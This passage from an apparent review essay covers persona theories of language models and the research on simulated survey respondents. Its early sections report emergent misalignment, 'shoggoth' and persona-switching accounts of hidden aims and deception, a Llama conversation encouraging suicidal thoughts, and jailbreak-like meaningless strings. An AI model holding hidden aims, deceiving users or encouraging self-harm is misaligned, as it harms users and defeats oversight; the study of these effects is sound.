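Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accept most of the case for many speakers and cite Andreas as well as Shanahan and colleagues. They add, in their persona selection model, that post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its personality, preferences and beliefs. On this view, "you" refers to a character in a text, and knowing that character's traits helps predict what the system will do.

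Their best evidence concerns how training on one task affects behaviour on others. In experiments on emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. On their account, a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. This also explains why the effect goes away when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then no sign of malice. The code is practically the same in both cases, so the difference would be hard to explain if the model simply learned to produce similar outputs. However, Marks and colleagues are explaining results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

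The behavioural evidence is that assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. A developer is very unlikely to have trained a model to say this, and the behaviour makes sense if the model builds the Assistant partly out of human characters. But "our ancestors" is the usual phrase in articles about evolution, so a model could repeat it without representing any character.

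Other evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that strengthens when the model becomes misaligned in this way. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Researchers could increase the bad behaviour by artificially strengthening the pattern, and reduce it by weakening the pattern. This suggests that the training drew on an existing representation of bad characters. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make inheritance look more common than it is.

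Some model behaviour fits no human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. Adding meaningless strings of characters to a prompt can also get models to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the underlying model's limited ability to portray a coherent Assistant. That may be right, but if every strange output counts as a failed portrayal, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

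An experiment with an imaginary coin flip is harder for them to explain, because the Assistant's preferences affected words that were supposed to come from a user. In the prompt, the user says that a coin will decide between two tasks, a harmless probability problem for heads and a plan to poison a city's water supply for tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the base model it came from usually gave each side about 50%.

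### Whether anything besides the character has aims

The coin flip is relevant to a dispute about whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with aims, meaning preferences about the future that it acts to fulfill. Marks and colleagues describe several positions.

At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction. In this view, the model itself has aims, possibly very alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine that runs the Assistant but, like the laws of physics, has no aims of its own. Another possibility is that the model plays a human-like actor who in turn plays the Assistant, perhaps unfaithfully. Or the model may be writing a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted, though the character doesn't intend this.

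The "router" view, which falls between the extremes, holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. Marks and colleagues show how this could lead to users being deceived even though no character lies. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so he isn't lying, but the user is still deceived. Checking only whether each character is honest would miss this.

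The coin flip result has at least two possible explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into the other characters, which is compatible with the operating system view. The result does count against the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor of text.

There are two general reasons to expect the character to account for most of the model's aims. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing an existing ability to portray people is simpler than developing a new source of aims. The evidence on the first point is mixed. Models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, but small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is,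 and say it could become less useful as developers do more post-training. Their impression is that this did not happen in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Locating the Assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured where a model's default character lies relative to other characters. (Jack Lindsey is an author of both this paper and the persona selection model, so the two are not independent.) The researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and pirate. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. The researchers averaged the model's activations over its answers to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role, then looked for the dimensions along which these vectors differ most.

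In all three models, the main dimension ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default answers lay close to the consultant end. With the most extreme roles placed at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from that end, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine dimensions. An average of all the characters would lie near the middle of every dimension, so the default's position near one end of the main dimension is some evidence against averaging in post-trained models. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers drew up the roles with the help of another model, and the list does not represent the people who wrote the training text.

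Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activations for default answers minus the average for fully adopted roles. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of this vector while the models wrote. Without steering, the models often took on a role but kept their identity as an AI. For example, when Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When they steered it further, its answer became cryptic and mystical.

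The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards its Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. This fits the claim that post-training selects and refines a kind of character the base model could already portray.

Post-training ties the model only loosely to that character. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the models about their own consciousness. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. So context can move a model away from the Assistant character even when nobody has asked for a persona.

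In one conversation, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts after moving away from the Assistant character. Keeping activations from falling below a normal level on the axis cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them, with little effect on tests of ability. But none of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, so the default character of current commercial systems may be more stable.

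Kang and colleagues come closer to the repeated sampling that would separate the three accounts. They had pairs of base and post-trained models each write eight versions of the next message in thousands of real conversations. On Reddit threads, the base model's versions differed more from one another than the post-trained model's did in every pair. Base models also scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure of how closely a set of generated messages matches a set of human ones, where 1 means the two are indistinguishable. Post-trained models scored much lower.

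In one example, a person planning a trip had a list of private preferences, and the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the speaker. The post-trained model, which had instructions to simulate the user, wrote like an assistant completing a task and immediately asked for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating.

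These results are consistent with base models having many speakers and post-trained models having a default character. But the results mostly concern wording and topic, and eight differently worded messages can all express the same opinion. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed to vary its answer on request, which suggests that post-trained models can be just as uniform when they choose between fixed answers.

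### Asking for five viewpoints

If a councillor follows Karpathy's advice and asks a chatbot for five viewpoints on a rent cap, they may come from five independent voices or from one author's idea of those voices.

Viewpoints listed in a single reply are not statistically independent. The model writes them in sequence, so the probability of each depends on the text before it. In the hidden-speaker account, the whole reply comes from one speaker z, most probably someone who writes balanced lists of viewpoints.

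The spread of opinions is a sign of this. With the original shares of 60% office workers, 30% students and 10% farmers, five independent draws would include no farmer 59% of the time and consist entirely of office workers 8% of the time. But someone writing a list of five viewpoints avoids repetition and would probably include one farmer, one student and so on. Such a list is useful for finding objections one hadn't thought of, but it doesn't show how many people hold each view.

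A model with one voice can still portray different minds well. In another of Andreas's examples, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, but it immediately added that Pat was wrong and explained why. Similarly, a model whose own answers favour rent control may, when asked to speak for a landlord, add corrections to the landlord's views.

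The other evidence is also mixed. Lu and colleagues found distinct activations for different roles, so the five voices probably differ in more than their labels. But the coin flip shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what other people in the text say. None of these studies compared five viewpoints in one reply with five real people, so it is still unknown how much the author distorts the voices.

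Using five separate conversations would stop each viewpoint from influencing the next. But if the prompt is the same each time, the same default character will probably answer all five. Giving each conversation a different persona helps, although the responses can still cluster into a few kinds, a problem known as persona collapse. Repeated samples from a base model come closest to independent draws. Kang and colleagues suggest having a base model write several candidates and a post-trained model choose one without rewriting it, which keeps most of the variety and filters out irrelevant text. Even then, the samples reflect the people who wrote the training text, who may be quite unlike the residents of the councillor's city.

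The main risk for the councillor is treating agreement among simulated economists as confirmation. If five real economists independently say that a cap will reduce the supply of flats, each adds some evidence. But when a model simulates five economists in one reply, their agreement may come from a single mistake in the model, and the councillor has learned little more than from asking once.

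## Simulating a population by describing its members

Argyle and colleagues proposed a way to make a model's answers reflect a chosen population rather than the people who wrote its training text. They wrote a short first-person description of each participant in a real survey, gave it to GPT-3, and had the model answer as that person. They called the simulated respondents a silicon sample.

Much of the appeal is practical. One of their studies cost $29 to run, while pollsters struggle to reach people. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, roughly 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Recht (2026) writes in a sceptical post, *Frontiers in Making up People*, that several startups and hundreds of papers were devoted to the idea by October 2026.

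### One model, many biases

Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases and that the prompt selects among them, whereas most earlier discussions had treated bias as a single property to measure and reduce. When the prompt described a conservative who was a strong Republican, GPT-3 called Democrats liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When it described an extremely liberal Democrat, GPT-3 called Republicans ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. Real partisans talk about each other in much the same way, so a researcher studying partisans wants the model to keep these prejudices.

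Algorithmic fidelity is their term for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in real human groups. They set out four criteria:

- Social science Turing test: people can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: someone who reads an answer can infer key facts about the person in the prompt.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
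- Pattern correspondence: ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

They gave no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. They limited the claim to groups and did not expect the model to reproduce particular individuals. Pattern correspondence is the hardest criterion to meet by accident. A caricature can satisfy the other three, and may do better than an accurate portrait on backward continuity because exaggeration makes the group easier to guess.

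### Replacing the model's mix of people

Let B stand for a backstory (the description of a person) and V for an answer, such as a vote for a certain candidate. Without any description, the hidden-speaker formula gives the share of a model's answers that are V:

P(V) = Σ_B P_model(V | B) × P_model(B)

The last factor, the model's own mix of speakers, reflects who writes on the internet. Silicon sampling replaces it with the mix of people in a representative survey:

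P(V) = Σ_B P_model(V | B) × P_survey(B)

Running the model once for each survey participant has the same effect as calculating the sum. B can be anything from a nationality to the transcript of a long interview. Argyle and colleagues mostly used about ten facts.

The replacement corrects the mix of people being simulated, but not the answers the model gives for them. Argyle and colleagues say the method works as long as the model gets P(V | B) right. If it doesn't, correcting the mix can make the estimate worse, as in this invented example of a region voting on a rent cap.

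| | Urban voters | Rural voters | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mix, model's answers | 70%, of whom 0.80 support it | 30%, of whom 0.30 support it | 0.65 |
| True mix, model's answers | 50%, of whom 0.80 support it | 50%, of whom 0.30 support it | 0.55 |
| True mix, true answers | 50%, of whom 0.80 support it | 50%, of whom 0.45 support it | 0.625 |

The model's default estimate is off by 0.025, and the corrected estimate is off by 0.075. In the default, having too many urban voters raised the estimate by 0.10 and underestimating rural support lowered it by 0.075, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Correcting the mix of voters removed only the first error.

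The wrong mix is still worth correcting, because errors can't be relied on to cancel. But a silicon sample with perfect demographics can be less accurate than a model given no description, and detecting this would require data from real rural voters.

### Three tests of GPT-3

The first study used an earlier survey in which Americans listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 produced matching lists, and 2,873 people judged 7,675 lists without knowing their source. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where random guessing would give 33%. Passing as human is an easy test when the text is only a few words long. The party guesses suggest that GPT-3's lists reflected their supposed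 writers, though less clearly than the human lists did.

The second study used GPT-3 to predict how participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, voted in three presidential elections. The backstories gave race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics and, except in 2020, feelings about the flag and state of residence. For each person, the researchers predicted a vote for whichever candidate, the Republican or the Democrat, GPT-3 was more likely to name when completing a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for".

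| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real votes, everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Votes that matched, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Votes that matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Votes that matched, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The correlations are tetrachoric, which means they treat each either-or variable as a continuous scale split at a cut-off and estimate how strongly the two scales correlate. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model can't have learned the 2020 results from it.

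The averages show the problem from the rent-cap example on a small scale in real data. For the 2020 election, GPT-3 gave Trump an average probability of 0.472, while 41.2% of the participants had voted for him. The backstories came from those same participants, so the mix of people was right, and the six-point error must lie in P(V | B). For 2012 and 2016, GPT-3 instead underestimated the Republican vote, by 1.3 and 4.5 points.

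The third study examined pattern correspondence more closely. GPT-3 received a mock interview containing a real participant's answers to eleven questions and had to supply the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. GPT-3's values were on average 0.026 lower than the human ones. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but strong associations in the human data mostly stayed strong and weak ones stayed weak. A more serious limitation is that GPT-3 only had to complete a real person's answers, which is much easier than inventing a whole respondent whose answers fit together.

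### How much party and ideology explain

The backstories in the voting study included each person's party and ideology. Even without a language model, one could predict that strong Republicans will vote for the Republican and seldom be wrong. GPT-3 was most accurate for voters like these. For independents in 2020, it did little better than chance, even though the backstories gave their race, age, ideology and church attendance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. That is fair, but independents are also the voters for whom a simulation could add the most information beyond party.

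Some of the other high scores are equally uninformative. In 2016, GPT-3 matched the votes of 95% of liberals, but almost all liberals voted for Clinton. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ was 0.73 for the whole sample but only 0.25 for liberals, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 93% agreement on their votes. As Argyle and colleagues point out, κ is unstable when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Liberals' votes were therefore a poor test of GPT-3, and the low value doesn't show that it misjudged them.

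In the paper's appendix, the researchers removed parts of the 2016 backstories or used one part alone. GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, and party worked better. With both removed, the remaining eight elements together still did better than any single element, so GPT-3 was combining information rather than relying on one label. The paper describes those eight as demographic factors, but they include church attendance and feelings about the flag, which are closely tied to politics in the United States. Adding a person's state or interest in politics slightly reduced accuracy.

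Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, separated the effects of political and demographic facts more cleanly. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer as each of 7,530 ANES participants and rate various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Personas with only political facts (ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics) gave almost the same average error as personas that also had age, gender, race, education, income and marital status. Personas with only the demographic facts gave much larger errors for political parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. For most other racial and religious groups, it made little difference which facts the persona included.

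Party and ideology therefore seem to explain most, but not quite all, of the success on political questions. Measuring how much the language model adds requires comparing it to a simple statistical model that has the same facts. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) notes that most studies of silicon samples make no such comparison.

### Objections from 2023 and 2024

Votes follow party unusually closely, so other opinions are a harder test. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 American groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Their measure starts from Wasserstein distance, W, and turns it into a similarity score from 0 to 1:

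similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options, so the greatest possible distance is N − 1. The researchers then used 500 contentious questions to try to make the models answer more like 22 of the groups. They named the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical statement, and in an instruction to pretend to be a member.

Most models moved only modestly closer to the group. The improvement was about the same for every group, so groups that a model represented badly by default were still represented worse than the rest. The scoring was also generous, because for each question it used whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers, and a researcher without those answers couldn't know which prompt to choose. But these prompts gave one trait at a time, while Argyle and colleagues gave about ten, so the study doesn't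 show that fuller descriptions would fail in the same way.

In *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate interviews with heart failure patients about exercise, matching each simulated patient to a real one. The main themes of the simulated and real interviews were strikingly similar, but the differences in structure and tone were even more striking. They concluded that GPT-3.5 lacked the fidelity for this research and that researchers must check fidelity again for each new question.

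That requirement is awkward because the check needs the human data that a silicon sample was supposed to replace. Argyle and colleagues suggested a more modest use. Once researchers have validated a model in some field, they could use it for pilot studies, to try out wordings and look for promising relationships before paying human participants.

Bisbee and colleagues' main results count against even this use. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the human ones and put the groups in nearly the same order, but the relationships behind the averages were much less reliable. The researchers used regressions to estimate how each personal characteristic related to the ratings with the others held constant. In the simulated data, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of the differing estimates had the opposite sign. Someone relying on the simulated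 data would therefore have got the direction of a relationship wrong in roughly one case in seven.

They also worked through a typical pilot study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hostility between supporters of the two parties has grown since 2012, and needs an 80% chance of detecting the change. Based on the ANES data, the study needs 129 participants. Based on the ChatGPT data, it needs only 16, because ChatGPT exaggerated the change (12.5 points instead of 7.8) and its simulated respondents varied only about half as much as real people. By the same calculation, a study with 16 real people would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the real change.

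Their remaining objection was that the results were not reproducible. The same prompt gave noticeably different ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. This may be less of a problem now. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Jahn, Klinke and others that repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated results were surprisingly consistent from wave to wave, though three weeks is a short time. The simulated samples were less good at reproducing people's answers.

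### Whether newer models have answered the objections

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are far behind current models, so some of these failures could have disappeared. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which reports that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. In the voting study, GPT-3 had matched between 94% and 97% of Black participants' votes. Both findings can be true, because a group can vote almost unanimously and still disagree about most other things.

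Election results provide a check on simulated data that doesn't depend on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The simulated data missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4 (both are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight). Fourteen races are too few to settle which is more accurate, and Verasight has an interest in the answer because it sells surveys of real people.

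Even if a silicon sample predicted elections accurately, it would not be a poll. Recht asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and observes that a forecaster doesn't need to talk to voters. A model that predicts results from party labels and past elections may forecast well. But a poll taken today could detect that opinion on rent caps changed last week, and a silicon sample could not unless someone put the news in the prompt.

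The method has had better results in market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a technique that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A model writes a free-text reaction to a product idea, and software converts it to a rating by comparing its meaning with a set of reference statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, the technique reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of test-retest reliability, which is how consistently people answer when asked again. Ranking products is much easier than describing a population, since the ranking could be right even if the simulation misrepresented every group. The same paper cites a review of 25 studies, which found that silicon samples matched people well for some outcomes but distorted groups in others.

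### Right averages, wrong people

Suppose half of a city's residents support a rent cap, half support building public housing, and 45% support both. If a simulation treats the two opinions as unrelated, only 25% of its residents will support both. Support for each policy will still be 50%, so comparing the simulation with the city one question at a time would not reveal the error.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, January 2026) tested for this kind of error by comparing two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small post-trained model, answer as members of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 Mini that other researchers had trained, each on Reddit posts by members of one group. The prompted model and OpinionGPT each answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey,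 an international survey of social, political and religious values.

For eight of the ten groups, the extra training brought answers to single questions closer to the human distribution than persona prompts did. To examine how questions were related, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out questions whose answers have no order. For every pair of questions, they measured how closely the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. They then correlated these values with the corresponding human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern.

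| Source of the answers | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 |
| Training on each group's posts | 0.090 |
| Human answers with the groups shuffled | −0.004 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 |

Persona prompts did slightly better than training a separate version of the model for each group, but the results of both methods were far closer to shuffled data than to real people. Williams and colleagues suggest that training the versions separately lets them drift apart, while all the personas draw on one model. The study covers a single small model, and its ten group averages can't show whether people who hold one opinion also tend to hold another.

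Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked at individual people. They treated each respondent as a complete set of answers to 100 questions, from either the World Values Survey or the ANES. For every real person, they found the most similar simulated person and the most similar other real person, and defined a coverage gap:

gap = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to other real)

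Here d₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of people have their nearest match. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample resembles the population as well as a second human sample would.

The six models Kumagae and Kaneko tested, all more recent than GPT-3.5, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the ANES. Kumagae and Kaneko also assembled artificial people by randomly drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. These artificial people scored 1.16 and 1.25 respectively, so they resembled the real population more than the models' personas did. They had an advantage because their answers came from the real data for the group they were imitating. However, this method preserved none of the relations between answers, and algorithmic fidelity means capturing those relations.

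Larger models, more reasoning, or a record of all the persona's earlier answers brought some results close to the patchwork or below it. None did as well as a standard statistical model that also reproduced the relations between pairs of questions (1.04 and 1.09). Adjusting the models' answers to match the real distribution for each question brought all six below the patchwork, but still above the statistical model. That adjustment also requires a real survey with the same questions, so it can't help anyone using a silicon sample to avoid running one.

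## How much description is needed to reproduce a person's views

Most personas in Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples consisted of about ten facts. If simulations misrepresent people because ten facts leave out too much, a fuller description should help. Researchers have tested this by simulating particular people from their survey answers or interviews, then comparing each simulation (often called a digital twin) with the real person's answers.

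### Adding demographic attributes

The first step is to add demographic details to a prompt that doesn't describe the person. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey. Two models answered as real respondents, covering more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. One version of the prompt listed up to eight attributes (gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity), and the other contained only the question.

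| Share of answers that matched the person's | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Demographic prompt | 36.6% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3%. Neither model's overall score changed significantly when the prompt included the attributes, and accuracy on most questions changed little. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 38.3% for the 27 Buddhists and rose from 32.8% to 37.1% for the 15 Orthodox Christians. Estimates for groups this small are noisy, so these figures are weak evidence about Buddhists in particular, but they show how accuracy can fall for some people while the overall score stays stable.

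Both models are weak by current standards. Llama-2-13B dates from 2023, and Qwen3-4B has only about four billion parameters. A stronger model might make better use of the same eight attributes, but it would still be limited by how closely those attributes are related to people's answers.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to estimate how much of the variation in people's judgments their recorded characteristics could explain. In ten datasets where people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, the characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation. For the 2012 US presidential vote, where the characteristics included political attitudes, they explained 72%.

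Hu and Collier then gave such characteristics to language models and had them answer 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variation that regression could explain, although the regression was fitted to the real answers and the model wasn't given them. But when regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the model's answers often explained almost none. The regression ignored combinations of characteristics, so the characteristics can probably explain somewhat more than it found. Even so, however the prompt is worded, someone's age and income reveal little about whether they will find a joke offensive.

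### From a paragraph to a two-hour interview

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; substantially revised in 2026) is the most thorough comparison of fuller descriptions. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and adding its own follow-up questions. The interviews covered participants' life stories and views on current issues, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also wrote a paragraph about themselves and completed surveys, economic games and experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys, games and experiments.

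In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant answering questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The simulations built from survey answers did not include the answers they had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers that matched |
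|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic prompt did only 1.1 points better than giving everyone the commonest answer. (That rule has an advantage, because one needs the real survey to know which answer is commonest.) The interview and the survey answers each added about nine points to the demographic result, and the two together added 12.4. Test-retest agreement was 19.1 points above the demographic result, so the combined description closed about 65% of that gap:

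(72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) = 12.4 / 19.1 ≈ 0.65

Test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. Suppose someone is undecided about a rent cap and supports it 80% of the time when asked. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always predicts support will be right 80% of the time. An ideal simulation could therefore beat 79.5%, so the combined description closed less than 65% of the gap to the best possible result.

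The often-quoted figure of 85% for this research is a normalised score from the 2024 version, which used the older model GPT-4o. Those simulations matched 68.85% of participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second for each person, then averaging the results, gives 0.85. Normalising also makes trivial methods look good. In the current data, always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale (59.3 / 79.5).

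A further test on 200 participants compared the simulations with a baseline simulation that had no description of the person. The demographic simulations agreed with the baseline 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time, so they were closer to the model's default than to the people they were supposed to represent. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the baseline 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

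Fuller descriptions also made accuracy more even between some groups. With demographic prompts, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups that the model predicted best and worst. With the combined description, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked again. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

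Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which sells simulations of this kind. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### What the model takes from an interview

The self-written paragraph did no better than a few demographic attributes, and its length is probably not the whole reason. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words on average, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. People writing about themselves include only what they think to mention, while an interviewer asks about many parts of their lives. Replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the benefit came mostly from the facts rather than the way people talked.

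Some of those facts answer the survey questions directly. Even with the near-duplicates removed, an interview contained the answer to about one in ten of the test questions, and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. This is a legitimate use of the information, but it makes the gain depend on how much the interview and the questions overlap.

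A model can get more from the same material if it is trained for the task. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' answers. It reached 75.2% with the interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2% with the demographic attributes. The second figure supports Hu and Collier's argument about limits, because even a model trained for this task could do little with demographics. Fine-tuning also requires real answers, which a researcher with a new question may not have.

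### Eight distortions

A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the sample as a whole. Park and colleagues measured eight previously reported distortions, first with demographic prompts and then with the combined description.

| Distortion | What it measures | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
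| Variance compression | Spread of the answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | How many options along the scale the answers have to move | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint | Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Dimensionality collapse | Share of the variation that lies along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
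| Ideological sorting | Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect-size inflation | Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Tendency to make the choice that earns most in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction was 53.5%. Seven distortions shrank by roughly half, but none of the eight disappeared.

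Over-constraint, dimensionality collapse and ideological sorting all concern how a person's answers relate to each other. Many real people hold mixed views (a conservative may support a rent cap, for example), but the simulated people were more predictable. With demographic prompts, a single dimension accounted for 43% of the variation in their answers, compared with 14% for the real participants. The combined description reduced this to 24%, a large improvement, but the simulated people were still much more consistent than real ones.

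Researchers who plan an experiment using an inflated effect size will recruit too few people, as in Bisbee and colleagues' pilot-study example. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to 1 / (effect size)², so a researcher who sees an effect 4.9 times its real size will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. This is only a rough guide, because 4.9 is the median of five experiments whose results varied.

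In one of the five studies, the human participants showed no clear effect. Simulations based on demographic prompts or self-written paragraphs showed a statistically significant effect, and those based on survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Only the simulations that included the interview showed no significant effect, as in the human data.

The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the gap when it had the interviews and survey answers, and 28% when it had only demographics. These figures may not hold for other systems, because the size of a distortion also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, for example, demographic prompts produced little variance compression.

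### When more detail adds little

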